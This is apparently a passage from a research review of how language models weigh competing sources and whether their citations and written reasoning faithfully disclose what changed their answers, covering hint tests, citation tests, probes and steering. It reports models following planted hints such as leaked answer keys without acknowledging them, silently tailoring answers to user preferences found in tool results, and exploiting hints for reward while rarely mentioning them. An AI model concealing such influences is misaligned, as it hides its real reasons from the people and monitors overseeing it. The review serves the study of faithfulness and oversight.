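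Pradhan and Goley say that models can detect these errors but don't use this ability when several sources compete. Support for this varies with the error. When the models reviewed the analyst's claim alone, they named the problem with the confidence interval 95% to 100% of the time. In a public health version, where the error was an implausibly high correlation, five models named it 75% to 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 only 20%. In a marketing version, the error was a p-value of 0.00003 from a test that could not produce one below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. No model named that error more than 23% of the time. The 74% figure pools all three versions, so it partly reflects an error that models usually missed even when asked to look for one.

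For the easiest error, the impossible figures seem to have added nothing to the analyst's influence on some models. Averaged over every pattern of agreement among the sources, the analyst's share of influence on Claude Opus 4.5's retention estimates was 60% with no statistics, 72% with valid ones and 60% with impossible ones. Sonnet's shares were 44%, 66% and 44%. The public health version is better evidence for Pradhan and Goley's claim. Opus named the error in the impossible correlation 96% of the time when it saw the claim alone, yet the analyst's share was 84% with that correlation and 75% with a valid one. But the review prompt led all six models to criticise every valid claim too, so naming an error under that prompt doesn't show that a model can tell good statistics from bad.

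Five models had reasoning that the experimenters could read, and it rarely mentioned the errors when several sources competed. These models questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of retention cases, but still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those. In the other two versions, they questioned the statistic in at most about 6% of cases.

Pradhan and Goley also tried telling models to evaluate all sources critically, which had almost no effect. They then gave the models a checklist of the exact problems to look for, which a real user could not have written without already knowing the errors. The table shows the SPI without and with this checklist.

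| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, no checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

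The checklist widened the gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics for all six models, from 0.10 to 0.28 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.01 to 0.22 for Opus. But it did not lower trust in the impossible statistics alone. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 also trusted the valid ones less, while Qwen and OLMo trusted both kinds more. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism, which is too strong, because the checklist helped the models tell the two kinds apart.

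To see where the problem arises, Pradhan and Goley trained linear probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo. When the analyst's claim appeared alone, a probe trained on one topic could usually separate valid from impossible statistics on another, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the four-source chat, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. This suggests that the models do not check the figures when several sources appear together, which would also explain why their reasoning seldom mentions the errors. Pradhan and Goley acknowledge that the models may encode the information in a form the probes can't read.

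### Source labels and repeated text

Sometimes a reader knows only what kind of source a claim comes from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two tables of facts about a fictional person, building or event that disagreed on one detail. They first measured the probability of each answer with no sources named, then attributed the tables to invented sources:

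source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 70% with them, its preference for A's source is 20 points. Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second.

Repetition reversed this ranking. When one social media user's table appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's. Two copies from different users had a similar effect. But when both users' names appeared above a single copy, the models still favoured the government, so the repeated text mattered far more than the number of users it came from. Telling models to assess credibility and disregard repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it.

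Repetition had much less effect in the binder scenarios. Repeating a report moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2.0 points and GPT-5.4's by 2.7, although the effect was 17 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and −23 for GPT-6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues used newer models, and their scenarios let the model trace each message to its original record. Either could explain the contrast, but neither study tests which does.

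Schuster and colleagues also asked models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated the same preference it had shown in its behaviour, but significantly more strongly. In 38, the stated preference was the opposite. For example, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B favoured information from younger people when resolving conflicts, but chose older people when asked who was more credible.

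Using fictional sources excludes the effect of anything a model has learned about particular organisations. With real sources, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that a model's preference for a source can completely override the content, and that simple instructions often fail to prevent this.

### Measured and assumed human preferences

These experiments show what changed the models' answers, but most did not test how people would respond to the same material. Wan and colleagues relied on earlier surveys of web users. Zhang and colleagues chose which cues to test from psychological research on how people weigh advice, and Pradhan and Goley chose theirs from research on how precise numbers and fluent writing affect judgment. Pradhan and Goley write that people stop trusting precise figures once the precision is recognisably impossible, but they did not show the chats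 to anyone. Many readers would probably miss the p-value too. Schuster and colleagues also compared their models with published findings about human trust.

*Label Over Logic?* (2026) showed people comments with and without logical fallacies, labelled as written by a human, an AI or both. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human and 2.88 for those labelled as AI. The study reports that such labels bias people's judgments of fallacies more than they bias models' judgments. When people and models differ, it may therefore be because people are using a poor cue.

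To avoid assuming which sources people trust, *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) had a separate group rate them before it compared people and models. The sources ranged from official text messages to remarks by a neighbour. The experimenters revised or dropped any item for which people did not find the supposedly trustworthy source more credible.

Researchers can also give models an experiment that people have already completed. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used data from a study of 10,195 people in 24 countries. The participants had rated vague New Age statements, attributed either to a particle physicist or to a spiritual leader, on a seven-point scale. In the sample of 301 people that Guan used, the scientist's statements scored 0.64 points higher. Six models then rated the same pairings of statement and speaker, once while playing each participant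 and once as themselves. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and role, the models found the spiritual leader more credible. In the other two, they rated the speakers about equally.

When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, ten of the twelve combinations favoured the scientist, although the new statements were just as meaningless. The models seem to have matched the speaker to the style of language. People might switch in the same way, but nobody has asked them to rate the physics versions. Each set also contained only two statements.

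A second comparison used data on how people react when a trusted expert calls the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". People lost 0.61 points of confidence in religious beliefs and 1.13 in scientific ones. Models playing those same people started with similar confidence, but their confidence in religious beliefs hardly changed (−0.25 to +0.09), while in scientific ones it fell by 1.01 to 1.58. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that competence and integrity usually increased trust in both people and models, but the models' judgments were more extreme and more consistent.

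Guan's third experiment again varied the source's track record. Two villagers forecast a river's level for twenty weeks, and one was right 18 times and the other 10. Each model then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely an explanation of a local event was when one villager or the other endorsed it. Five of the six models rated natural explanations, such as a fever spread by goat pens, 18 to 30 points higher when the better forecaster endorsed them than when the other did. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was at most 6 points. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, recalled the record and used it to judge new river forecasts, but gave it almost no weight in rating either kind of explanation.

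Part of this difference could arise because the models gave the spiritual explanations almost no credence to begin with. When Guan set the story in a village where spirits exist, the difference disappeared for Qwen3.5-27B but remained for the other four models that had shown it. It may be reasonable to trust a forecaster only about natural causes, and many people might do the same, but this experiment had no human participants.

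## Checking whether citations and written reasoning name what changed the answer

Most people who use a language model read the support it gives for an answer, such as a citation beside a sentence or the reasoning it wrote before answering, but never change the input to see what affects the answer. Researchers test citations and reasoning by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the citation or reasoning implies it should.

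### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document also influenced the sentence. In the paper's example, someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and one retrieved document states that it is Berlin. A model that learned the answer in training could write "Berlin" and then look for a document that agrees. Its citation would be correct but unfaithful, and would look exactly like a faithful one. The paper calls this post-rationalization, which means giving a reason or citation that fits an answer reached in another way.

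Experimenters tested whether Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, cites its sources faithfully. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions, each with five documents. They then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it at the end of a different document and ran the model again. Because the pasted phrase had no context, they assumed that a model citing its sources faithfully would ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was a relevant document the model had not cited before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

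The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, but this result doesn't show that. The 57% is a share of altered documents, and it covers only the 63% to 70% of runs in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer. Ordinary documents don't have pieces of the answer pasted into them. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may have added a citation to the altered document while still relying on, and citing, the original.

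The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that always answers from memory and then cites the best supporting document would never cite a document just because the phrase was pasted into it. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be above or below 57%. The test does show that a few matching words are often enough to get a document cited.

### Repeating the test with a control

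Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

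When Khan and Bhuyan pasted the words into relevant but uncited passages, the citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia question sets, and 2.9% on a set that uses web pages. They summarise the Wikipedia results as about one in seven, but the three Wikipedia sets together give 145 of 1,123 cases, or about one in eight.

They also ran the model on the same passages without the pasted words, as a control. This matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of such a passage counts, the pasted words seem to work 79% to 90% of the time, but the model had cited all of these passages before the words were added. If only citations for the chosen sentence count, the rate is 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues report checking citations for the chosen phrase, so the error of counting earlier citations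 may not affect their 55%.

Part of the gap between 57% and 14% exists because the studies counted different runs. In Khan and Bhuyan's controls, the four words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers. Counting only the runs where they appeared would raise the Natural Questions figure to about 23% at most. The one-citation rule probably explains some of the remaining gap, since Qwen had to drop the right passage to cite the altered one.

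Moved citations also may not always be faults, since the altered passage does contain the pasted words and the prompt told the model to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check the cases by hand. Their models all have 7 billion parameters and share a base model from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current search assistants.

### How a model decides to cite

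van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to look for the cause of a citation in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked short factual questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a document that stated the answer or one that stated an unrelated fact. They then copied activations between the two runs and measured how far the model's preference moved between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence.

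Swapping the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question could break or restore the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The activations where the model produced the answer mattered less. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model cites largely because a name in the question matches a name in the document, and that this process can run alongside answering.

The unrelated documents weaken the claim about names because they were about other subjects and so lacked both the name and the answer. A document with the name but not the answer, such as one about Uganda's currency, would show whether the name alone is enough. There is stronger evidence that citing and answering are partly separate. Van Dort and Heuss restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers, by amplifying the components that favoured citing. They also removed 9 of 13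 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy, by weakening the components that citations depended on.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

A tester can work out which documents affected the answer without asking the model for citations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called MIRAGE. It compares the model's probabilities for each word of the answer with and without the documents, and keeps the words whose probabilities shift most. It then uses gradients to find which document words pushed the model towards each of those answer words, and cites the documents they came from.

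On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human labels 79% to 87% of the time, depending on its settings. A much larger model, which used machine translation and judged whether each document implied the answer, agreed 84% of the time. On longer answers, Qi and colleagues scored citations from 0 to 100 by comparing them with the larger model's judgments. For answers from Zephyr 7B, MIRAGE's citations scored 45.6 and Zephyr's own scored 30.6. For Llama 2 7B, the scores were almost equal, at 27.6 and 26.0.

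These scores measure correctness, meaning whether the cited documents support the answer. A perfectly faithful method, which would cite only documents the model used, would lose points whenever the model answered from memory while a supporting document was in the prompt. The case for MIRAGE's faithfulness therefore depends mainly on how it works and on a few examples.

*ContextCite* (2024) tests its method more directly. The method removes random sets of sources, records how the probability of the original response changes, and scores each source by fitting a simple model that predicts this probability from the sources that remain. The paper then measures how far the probability falls when the top-scoring sources are removed, and whether the scores predict the effect of other removals. ContextCite consistently beat the alternatives, even when it used only 32 random removals. Because these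 sometimes take out both copies of a repeated fact, the method can credit both copies where leave-one-out would credit neither.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) applies leave-one-out to whole passages, scoring each by how much its removal lowers the log probability of the response. If removing a passage lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, its score is log 4, or about 1.4. To separate passages that the model used from those whose content it had already learned, the paper divides each positive score by the total and labels a passage as used if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. But at least one passage must reach that share whenever any score is positive, so the rule can label a passage as used when it hardly mattered. Suppose the model can answer so well without the passages that removing one lowers the probability from 0.80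 to 0.79, and removing any other has no effect. That one passage has a share of 1 and is labeled as used.

### The hint test for written reasoning

A written chain of thought seldom cites a document for each step, so researchers need another way to check it. The usual test plants a hint in the prompt and looks for it in the reasoning. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Ask a model 1,000 questions with four options each and record its answers.
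2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option the model did not choose, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option. Suppose there are 230.
4. Count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint. If 80 do, the rate is 80 / 230, or 35%.

Some answers would have changed anyway, because models can respond differently to any change in the prompt. Suppose another 60 answers moved to one of the two options that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one, which is 30 per option. About 30 of the 230 switches to the hinted option are then probably chance as well, and the corrected rate is

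mentions / (switches to the hint − chance switches) = 80 / (230 − 30) = 40%

This assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint in a chance switch. If it sometimes does, 40% is too high.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biases to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers moved towards the bias, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

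Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to, whereas later models learn to reason at length during training. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that these reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models, even after accounting for false positives. The rates can still be low. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested six kinds of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a long chain of thought is not evidence that the model has disclosed what changed its answer.

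### Rates by type of hint

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 exam questions and found 10,276 cases in which a text hint changed the answer. Young counted every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint, without correcting for chance.

Two classifiers then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. The other counted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor said", as acknowledging the hint, and sent the rest to three other models, which voted on it. The last column of the table comes from a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), which searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords. The column gives the share of cases in which keywords appeared only in the reasoning.

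| Hint | Acknowledged, per Sonnet | Acknowledged, per phrases and vote | Keywords only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% | 72.2% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% | 38.7% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% | 55.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| It comes from a leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% | 62.7% |

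The measured rate of acknowledgment depends as much on the classifier as on the hint. Overall, Sonnet found acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases and the other classifier in 82.6%. The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate with Sonnet and the highest with the other classifier. Much of this gap probably comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. If a model writes that the professor favours C, works through the chemistry and settles on C, the phrase search counts an acknowledgment, while Sonnet may attribute the answer to the chemistry, and neither reading is clearly wrong.

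Rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, as judged by Sonnet. Model size explained little of this variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found for a model of the same name. Young suggests that the later study used more explicit hints and a more lenient classifier, and that the provider may have updated the model. Rates from different hint studies can't be compared unless the studies use the same hints and classifier.

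The companion study is more relevant to users, who often see only the final answer. In 55.4% of its 10,506 cases, the reasoning contained keywords about the hint but the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5% of cases. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, these keywords appeared in 93% of the chains of thought but in none of the 819 answers.

Young interprets this as models filtering what they show, but a simpler explanation for part of the gap is the length of the reasoning. It typically runs to thousands of tokens, which gives any keyword more chances to appear. Some keywords, such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", are also ordinary words that a long argument may contain for other reasons. The figures for the leaked answer key are more convincing because "stolen" and "unauthorized" seldom appear in an exam answer by accident.

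### Preferences found in a user's files

Exam hints are artificial, and a model working as an agent can pick up cues from many places besides the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions where the right answer is debatable. One question concerns a county board's upcoming vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also reveals the user's political leaning, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. The cue is either a plain summary of that leaning or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer it.

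Gema and colleagues ask more of the reasoning than a mention. It has to state that the model is tailoring its answer to the preference. They report two linked rates:

unrecorded adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the tailoring)

If half of the answers follow the preference and this is disclosed in the reasoning for 60% of them, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without disclosing it.

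For all 15 models, the reasoning stated the tailoring less often when the cue came from a tool rather than the user, and less often when the cue was raw material rather than a summary. With both kinds of cue pooled, the gap between user and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Unrecorded adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. This is worrying for anyone who oversees agents, since agents get much of their information from tools.

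Some of these answers may match the preference by coincidence, in which case the model had no tailoring to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the same model had already taken a firm position without the cue. Coincidence also doesn't easily explain why it mattered where the cue appeared, since the cue's wording was the same in both places.

The absolute rates again depend on the judge. The reported figures come from Claude Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6-Luna found more stated tailoring for every model. But the main findings held with the second judge, and the two judges ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

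Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unrecorded adoption between cues in the user's message and cues from a tool for seven models, and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded adoption rose for cues in the user's message, so the smaller gap was not a sign of progress.

### Changing whole concepts in a question

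The hint test can only detect the influence of something the experimenter planted. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, test the content that was already in the question. A helper model lists the concepts in a question, such as two job candidates' ages, skills and genders. It then rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed, so that the text still reads naturally. The effect of a concept is the difference between the model's answers before and after the change, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

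effect = Σ P′(y) log [P′(y) / P(y)]

P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the change. If several changes are possible, the effect is the average over them.

In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. With the genders swapped, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 log(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 log(0.30 / 0.74), or about 0.42. The explanations cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages but never their genders.

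Matton and colleagues score each question by correlating how much each of its concepts affects the model's answer with how often the model's explanations present that concept as a reason. The table shows a question about a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say which of them is generally incompetent, or that this can't be determined.

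| Concept | GPT-3.5, effect | GPT-3.5, given as a reason | GPT-4o, effect | GPT-4o, given as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o scores −0.34 because its explanations always cite what the men were doing, which barely affected its answers, and never their wealth, which affected them a lot. Both models nearly always said the question was too ambiguous to settle. But when the experimenters removed the mention of wealth, both often picked the man asking for help. Mentioning social class seems to have triggered a learned caution that the explanations left out.

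GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth either. The score is a correlation across only three concepts, so one good match is enough to make it high. Matton and colleagues therefore argue that the pattern of omissions is at least as important as the score. GPT-3.5 had the highest average score on the social bias questions (0.75, against 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o), but its explanations were more likely than GPT-4o's to hide a social bias. The averages come from 30 questions and have wide, overlapping margins of error, so the ranking is uncertain.

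The scores were lower on medical exam questions, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude. One question described a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect on its choice of treatment. They nearly always cited her vital signs, which a doctor would find reasonable but which had about a fifth as much effect.

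The method depends on the helper model, which sometimes makes mistakes. It can also fail when the model can infer one concept from another, such as an applicant's education from their job title.

### Whether the tests measure faithfulness

All of these tests of written reasoning compare some of a model's outputs with others. *Position* (2026) describes such tests as checks of self-consistency, which measure whether the model's account of its decision matches how it behaves when someone changes the input. A faithful explanation should pass, but passing does not prove that an explanation is faithful. For example, a model that listed everything in the prompt as a reason would pass every hint test without showing which parts it had used. Reasoning that fails because it leaves out a hint may still report other real causes of the answer, and may still help a monitor notice misbehaviour.

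One way to check a test is to run it on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by editing the facts stored in models. If a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored the fact that she is a singer, an explanation that cites her singing is faithful. By editing what the model has stored, the experimenters can produce pairs of explanations in which they know which one fits the model. They then measure a test's diagnosticity:

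diagnosticity = P(the test scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one)

A test that guesses at random would score 0.5. Filler Tokens was the best test overall across fact-checking, analogies, counting and multi-step reasoning. It replaces the written reasoning with meaningless text and checks whether the answer changes. No test was best for every task and model. Tests that measure a change in probability generally did better than those that record only yes or no, though they could be sensitive to noise. This supports Siegel and colleagues' argument for measuring probabilities instead of counting flipped answers. The comparison depends on the quality of the edits, because an edit that changed a model's answers without changing how it reached them would mislabel a pair.

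### Training and steering models towards faithful explanations

Training a model to give correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared their base model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. Across four datasets, none of the agents was significantly less likely than the base model to follow the pasted words, and one followed them more often on web pages (5.9%, against 2.9% for the base model). The study could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more. It also gave the agents a fixed set of passages, although they had been trained to search for themselves.

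For written reasoning, Young reports that Chen and colleagues saw modest gains from this kind of training, but the gains then levelled off. When a model learned in training to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer, so mentioning the hints did not increase it.

Rewarding faithful explanations directly is difficult because, as *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out, there are no fixed right answers to train on. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on the model's current behavior, which training changes, so developers can't prepare the examples once and reuse them. The paper also reports that models trained on example explanations could correctly identify which factors had influenced them but struggled to include those factors when they explained a decision.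 *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses approximate targets, built to match the words that affected the model's predictions more closely than the model's own explanations do.

Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, steer a model without training it. After a hint has changed an answer, they ask the model to explain its choice. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, the attribution method that Brandl and Eberle tested, to score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer. While the model writes its explanation, they raise its attention to the high-scoring words:

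new attention = old attention + α × relevance score

If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text becomes repetitive. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's explanations acknowledged the hint, across 1,000 changed answers per hint. The experimenters either asked the model a general question about its reasons or told it specifically to list any hints from outside the question.

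| Hint | General question | General, steered | Pointed question | Pointed, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer key | 8.6% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 62.3% |
| Metadata | 3.0% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 13.4% |
| Professor's opinion | 36.1% | 47.7% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| Grading code | 2.8% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |

Steering helped in every row, but asking a more pointed question helped more for three of the four hints. With Qwen2.5 7B, though, steering helped more than the pointed question for every hint except the professor's opinion. Even with both methods, Llama's explanations left out the metadata hint in almost seven out of eight cases.

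How often an explanation acknowledges a hint also depends on who gave the hint. When a hint from a Stanford professor changed Llama's answer, the unsteered explanation acknowledged it 21% of the time. When the hint came from a taxi driver, the rate was 2%. Steering raised these rates to 44% and 13%.

The test includes only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so any method that made models mention hints more often would score well. To show that steering makes explanations more faithful, and not just more likely to mention hints, experimenters would also need to count how often models mention hints that did not change the answer.

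The same problem arises when developers train on the tests. *Position* proposes using measures of self-consistency as training objectives, and Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model whenever its citation follows pasted words. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) mentions earlier work that improves citations with rewards based on removing context. These rewards at least depend on how the model behaves, unlike a reward for correct answers. But a model could learn to ignore four words pasted at the end of a passage and still cite documents it never used, so developers would have to check the result with a test not used in training.

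## Testing whether readers can tell what mattered to a model

Besides checking whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint, readers infer which remarks led to which and how the model would handle a similar case. Researchers can test both inferences by asking readers questions and checking their answers with experiments on the model.

### Picking the sentence that changed a later one

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, started with 15 simple school maths problems. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solved them all and wrote out their reasoning. The experimenters then deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the next sentence again. A sentence c influences a later sentence t if

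M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s꜀)

Here M(…) is the sentence the model writes after the question q and the listed sentences, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. A separate model rated how similar they were, and the experimenters discarded borderline ratings. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would write it again.

Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences to choose from. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted. Participants also saw how the changed target would begin, which an ordinary reader wouldn't know. They took a median of 44 seconds per question, and the best performers earned a bonus.

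The average score was 29%, or 14 to 15 correct answers, when guessing would give 12 or 13. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Scientific training, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of 25 questions.)

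Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, which is worse than guessing. Something in Qwen's texts must have led them to choose the wrong sentences. The difference between the two models is less certain, because the statistical test accounted for variation between participants but not between questions, and there were only about 25 questions per model.

### The sprint question

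In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance he runs each week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Option | Sentence in the reasoning | Target sentence after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| A | Remark that James is doing sprints | Same meaning |
| B | Restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | Same meaning |
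| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | "So first, maybe I should find ..." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | Same meaning |

The model can write the target without B because the problem itself gives the distance. Deleting C makes the model begin with a plan instead of the target. B still looks like the natural choice because it is the only option that contains the number in the target.

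The model may still have gotten the number from B, since deleting one of two copies can leave the answer unchanged. A participant who chose B was wrong about the effect of deletion but may have been right about the source.

Deleting C also gives no reason to expect a different total, because the answer is 540 metres whether the model first states the distance or first makes a plan. Levy and colleagues did not test whether any deletion changed a final answer.

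Another question shows how unpredictable these effects can be. A model correctly worked out that 16 glasses cost $64, then wrote "Wait, is that right?" When the experimenters deleted its opening words, "Okay, let's see", it skipped this check. Most participants had instead chosen the sentence that calculated the discounted price. Skipping the check didn't matter here because the answer was correct, but on a harder problem it could leave a mistake uncorrected.

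Some influential sentences did contain relevant facts. In a question about sheep in three cities, the target multiplied Seattle's 20 sheep by four, and the influential sentence gave that number. Most participants instead chose the sentence that gave the ratio, although the model had repeated the ratio just before the target.

### Conclusions that survive

The study gives good evidence that people can't reliably tell from reading a model's reasoning which sentence led to another. They failed on easy problems, with a hint and with money at stake. Agreement between readers is also weak evidence that they are right, since 15 of the 25 answers that most participants shared were wrong.

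Readers' shared impressions contained some information. Across all 50 questions, the most popular answer was right 20 times, which would happen by guessing only about 1% of the time. Levy and colleagues call this consensus a shared illusion, which is too strong given that result.

The study also doesn't support the claim that models use language under "vastly different rules than humans", because it didn't compare their reasoning with human reasoning. People might do equally badly if asked which sentence in a classmate's working led to a later one. Excluding the sentence just before the target may also have removed many of the links readers find easiest to see.

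Another weakness of the deletion tests is that each compared only one output with one other, because the models always wrote the most probable next word. If two continuations were almost equally likely, a tiny shift in probability could replace one with the other and count as an influence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for variation between runs instead of treating single outputs as conclusive. Regenerating each sentence many times, as Macar and colleagues did in their study of deleted ideas, would separate slight influences from large ones.

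The scores also do not show that readers misjudge what decided a model's final answer. And a person or an automated monitor could notice a stated plan to cheat without knowing which earlier sentence prompted it.

### Predicting a model's answers to changed questions

Someone who understands why a model made a decision should be able to predict its decisions in similar cases. Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer do this. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed question. Suppose the claims officer reads that the insurer's model refused a claim because the policy excludes slow leaks. She would predict another refusal if only the postcode changed, but the model would approve the claim.

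Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran early tests of this kind. They collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 students about the outputs of models that classified film reviews or estimated incomes from census data. Students made predictions before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods. They balanced cases that the model had got right and wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the correct answer.

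The attribution method LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the census data but by 1 point on the reviews. Another method, which explains a classification by showing the most similar stored example, raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points. The 11-point and 9.5-point gains were the only clear ones in 20 overlapping comparisons, and chance would produce about one. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed moderate gains. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them with changed inputs.

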